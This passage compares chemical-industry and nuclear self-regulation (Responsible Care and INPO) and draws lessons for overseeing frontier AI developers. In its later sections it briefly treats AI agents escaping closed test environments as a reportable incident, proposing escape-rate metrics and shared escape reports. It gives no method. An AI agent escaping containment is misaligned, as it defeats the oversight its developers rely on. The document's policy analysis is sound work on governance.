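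*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from members' plants with those from other chemical plants before and after the change. It found no statistically significant effect in data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Neither result rules out a small benefit.

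The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing goals. They didn't enforce any particular level of emissions, so a company with modest goals and tidy procedures could pass. The auditors in Gujarat, by contrast, measured chimney emissions.

Certifying management systems may sometimes help. The scheme copied an international standard, ISO 14001, and the 2013 draft cites two careful studies which found that facilities certified under that standard cut pollution more than others did. But those facilities chose to be certified, and even a careful study may not fully separate the effect of the standard from the enthusiasm of the companies that volunteer for it.

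The AI audits that Illinois will require could have the same weakness. If a developer's framework contains no measurable limits, its audit will resemble the one that chemical companies passed without reducing their pollution.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979. Within the year, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The oil spill commission described how it worked in about 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites:

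1. Every two years, a team of about 20 people visited each site for two weeks. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on long loan from the industry, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection.
2. The team watched the staff at work, including how they handled simulated emergencies, and INPO graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5.
3. At a yearly conference, INPO's president showed the grades of every plant to the 26 chief executives in a private room. Anyone with a plant graded 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 would trigger a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.
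4. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, looked at the grades and charged well-run plants less. A utility that left INPO would have had to arrange equally good oversight or risk losing its cover.

INPO paid its inspectors salaries comparable to the industry's, so it could hire people who knew as much as the staff they inspected. Its board consists mainly of utility executives. In its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, calls it unique that the utilities chose to oversee INPO while giving it the authority to press them for change.

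The NRC's power to close plants gave INPO's criticism much of its force. Starting in December 1984, INPO reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. It sent more inspectors and sterner letters, but the company's response remained unsatisfactory until the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

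INPO is still active. It has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an interview with one of its executives. It also accredits the utilities' training programmes, and the NRC checks each year that the accreditation process meets federal rules.

### How much credit does INPO deserve?

American reactors have become safer by several measures since INPO began work. The oil spill commission reported far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in collective radiation accident rates since the 1980s, and concluded that INPO appeared to have helped.

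It is hard to say how much INPO improved reactor safety, because nearly every utility joined at about the same time. Researchers could compare chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care, but they have no similar group of American reactors outside INPO. Serious accidents are also too rare for researchers to compare the years before and after 1979 with much confidence.

According to David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, the NRC also inspected plants more often after the accident, demanded more detailed reports of unusual events, and closed several plants for years in the late 1980s. It might have achieved much of the improvement without INPO.

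Deregulation and mergers in the electricity market may also account for some of the nuclear industry's improvements after the 1980s. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, an NBER paper by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, links them to a 10 percentage-point rise in the operating efficiency of nuclear plants. They can't explain the improvements of the 1980s, because utilities didn't begin selling reactors to independent companies until the late 1990s. The trade group's own account, NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), credits the utilities, the NRC, INPO and a shift towards regulating the largest risks.

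INPO's contribution is even harder to measure because it keeps its grades secret, so outsiders can't check whether plants with good grades have fewer accidents. A magazine from the electricians' union IBEW reported that one plant rose from a 3 to a 1 in two years. The NRC had also rated that plant among the two worst in the country, so the two bodies agreed in at least this case. The Union of Concerned Scientists has sometimes criticised INPO for lax inspections and questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

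The evidence that INPO succeeded is weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care failed to cut pollution. The INPO evidence is mostly the history of one industry, while the chemical studies compare thousands of plants.

### Why the results may have differed

Nuclear utilities had several advantages over chemical companies.

| Condition | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Expulsion, which the association never used | Pressure from other chief executives, higher insurance premiums and reports to the NRC |
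| Few members | 130 to 160 firms, in an industry of about 1,500 | 26 utilities in about 2010 |
| Observable performance | Public emissions data, but no targets or outside inspections | Regular inspections by experts |
| Shared losses | A common reputation | A common reputation and a mutual insurer |
| Credible public regulator | Officials enforced pollution law but not the codes | The NRC can shut a plant |

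An invented example shows how the first two conditions work together. Suppose a precaution costs one firm $5 million and spares the industry $100 million in lost business. In an industry of 26 equal firms, the firm's own share of the benefit is $3.8 million, so it won't take the precaution voluntarily. A $2 million saving on its insurance would make the precaution worthwhile. In an industry of 1,500 equal firms, its share is only about $67,000, and the same saving would not be enough.

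Observable performance is not enough to prevent free-riding without sanctions. Toxic emissions were among the best-measured kinds of corporate behaviour in the country, and the association could have identified its worst members from the same public records that King and Lenox used.

Two cases can't show which condition matters most. Peach Bottom suggests the regulator was crucial, since INPO's criticism achieved little there until the NRC closed the plant. King and Lenox likewise suspect that self-regulation needs explicit sanctions from informed outsiders. They also note that government regulation limited competition between nuclear utilities, so a careful utility had less to fear from careless competitors.

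### How frontier AI compares

Frontier AI clearly meets only one of the five conditions, having few firms. The main American developers are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. If they were equal in size, each would receive $20 million of the $100 million benefit in the example and would be willing to pay $5 million for the precaution.

Competition could easily reverse that decision. In the earlier example of a company with $65 billion in revenue, each day of delay cost about $4.5 million. If the precaution delayed a release by four days, its total cost to the developer would be $23 million, more than the developer's share of the benefit.

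A nuclear plant faces a different trade-off because it earns money by running steadily, so a safety problem that shuts it down also stops its income. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2011) reports that independent companies had bought about half of American reactors over the previous 15 years. INPO survived this change, so a profit motive alone need not destroy such a programme. But an AI developer can gain far more from being first to release a model than a power company can from being first to sell electricity.

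Rivalry would also make peer inspection difficult. OpenAI is unlikely to let Anthropic's engineers examine an unreleased model for two weeks. INPO has a milder version of this problem with companies developing new reactors. Its executive told Gallier that INPO is negotiating nondisclosure agreements with some of them and has barely spoken to others. Independent assessors are therefore a better model for AI than inspectors lent by competitors, although the assessors may know less about how a leading laboratory works.

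Sanctions are also weak. The industry's voluntary arrangements carry no legal penalties, and state fines for breaking a framework have little effect if the framework contains only minimal commitments.

AI developers' performance is hard to compare because each developer chooses its own tests. Nuclear plants in INPO's programme all report the same data, though some began only about three years ago. AI companies could start by reporting a simple measure, such as how often their agents escape a closed environment. A company with four escapes in two million hours of agent work would have a rate of two per million hours, while one with three escapes in half a million hours would have a rate of six per million. But a company that looks harder will find more escapes, so inspectors would have to check the logs before anyone ranked the developers. King and Lenox faced a similar problem, since members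 of Responsible Care may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more accurately.

Some accidents at one AI developer would probably hurt the others too, but it isn't clear how many. The oil spill commission blamed the reaction to Three Mile Island for stopping the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades. After a moderate AI accident, competitors might gain as customers switch to them. It might take a much larger one to turn the public against all AI developers.

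A mutual insurer could make developers share losses from smaller accidents too. The nuclear insurer covers damage to the utilities' own plants and business, while federal law limits what operators owe for an accident. An AI insurer would also need to cover harm to outsiders. Otherwise, its premiums would give developers no reason to prevent accidents that mainly hurt other people.

The biggest gap is that no American agency licenses frontier models the way the NRC licenses reactors. The June 2026 interventions against Anthropic and OpenAI showed that the government can restrain developers, but without published standards, an industry body can't tell its members what will lead to a shutdown.

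A regulator can also lose its credibility. The government has ordered the NRC to rewrite its licensing rules to speed up approvals, and the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) warns that the changes must not damage public confidence in the agency's independence.

### Developers outside the national regime

Foreign developers are a harder problem for AI than foreign reactors are for American utilities. A badly run foreign reactor can damage the reputation of nuclear power everywhere, but it seldom takes customers from American plants. A foreign AI developer can damage the AI industry's reputation and also take customers from American developers. Foreign models with public weights, such as Kimi K3, already give American companies an alternative to domestic ones.

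A national regime can still remove much of the danger. Suppose five developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of a serious accident in a given year. The chance of at least one accident is about 23 percent. If regulation reduces the risk to 1 percent at four of them but doesn't cover the fifth because it is abroad, the chance falls to about 9 percent. Covering the fifth as well would reduce it to about 5 percent. The benefit of a domestic rule would be smaller if customers moved to the foreign developer because it was cheaper or faster, or if the domestic companies then persuaded Congress to relax the rule.

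Nuclear operators have extended peer review across borders. After the Chernobyl disaster, they formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which now works alongside INPO. INPO's executive told Gallier that its staff visit a reactor at Shidao Bay in China several times a year and that the association is setting up a regional centre in Shanghai. Several utilities moved from the association's Moscow centre to its Paris centre because of the war in Ukraine, but the cooperation has continued.

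American and Chinese AI developers are unlikely to accept such visits soon, because they compete for customers and their governments treat AI as a matter of national security. The developers could begin by exchanging accident reports. INPO removes the name of the plant before it shares a lesson with other operators, and an AI developer could similarly leave out its training methods when it describes how an agent escaped a test environment.
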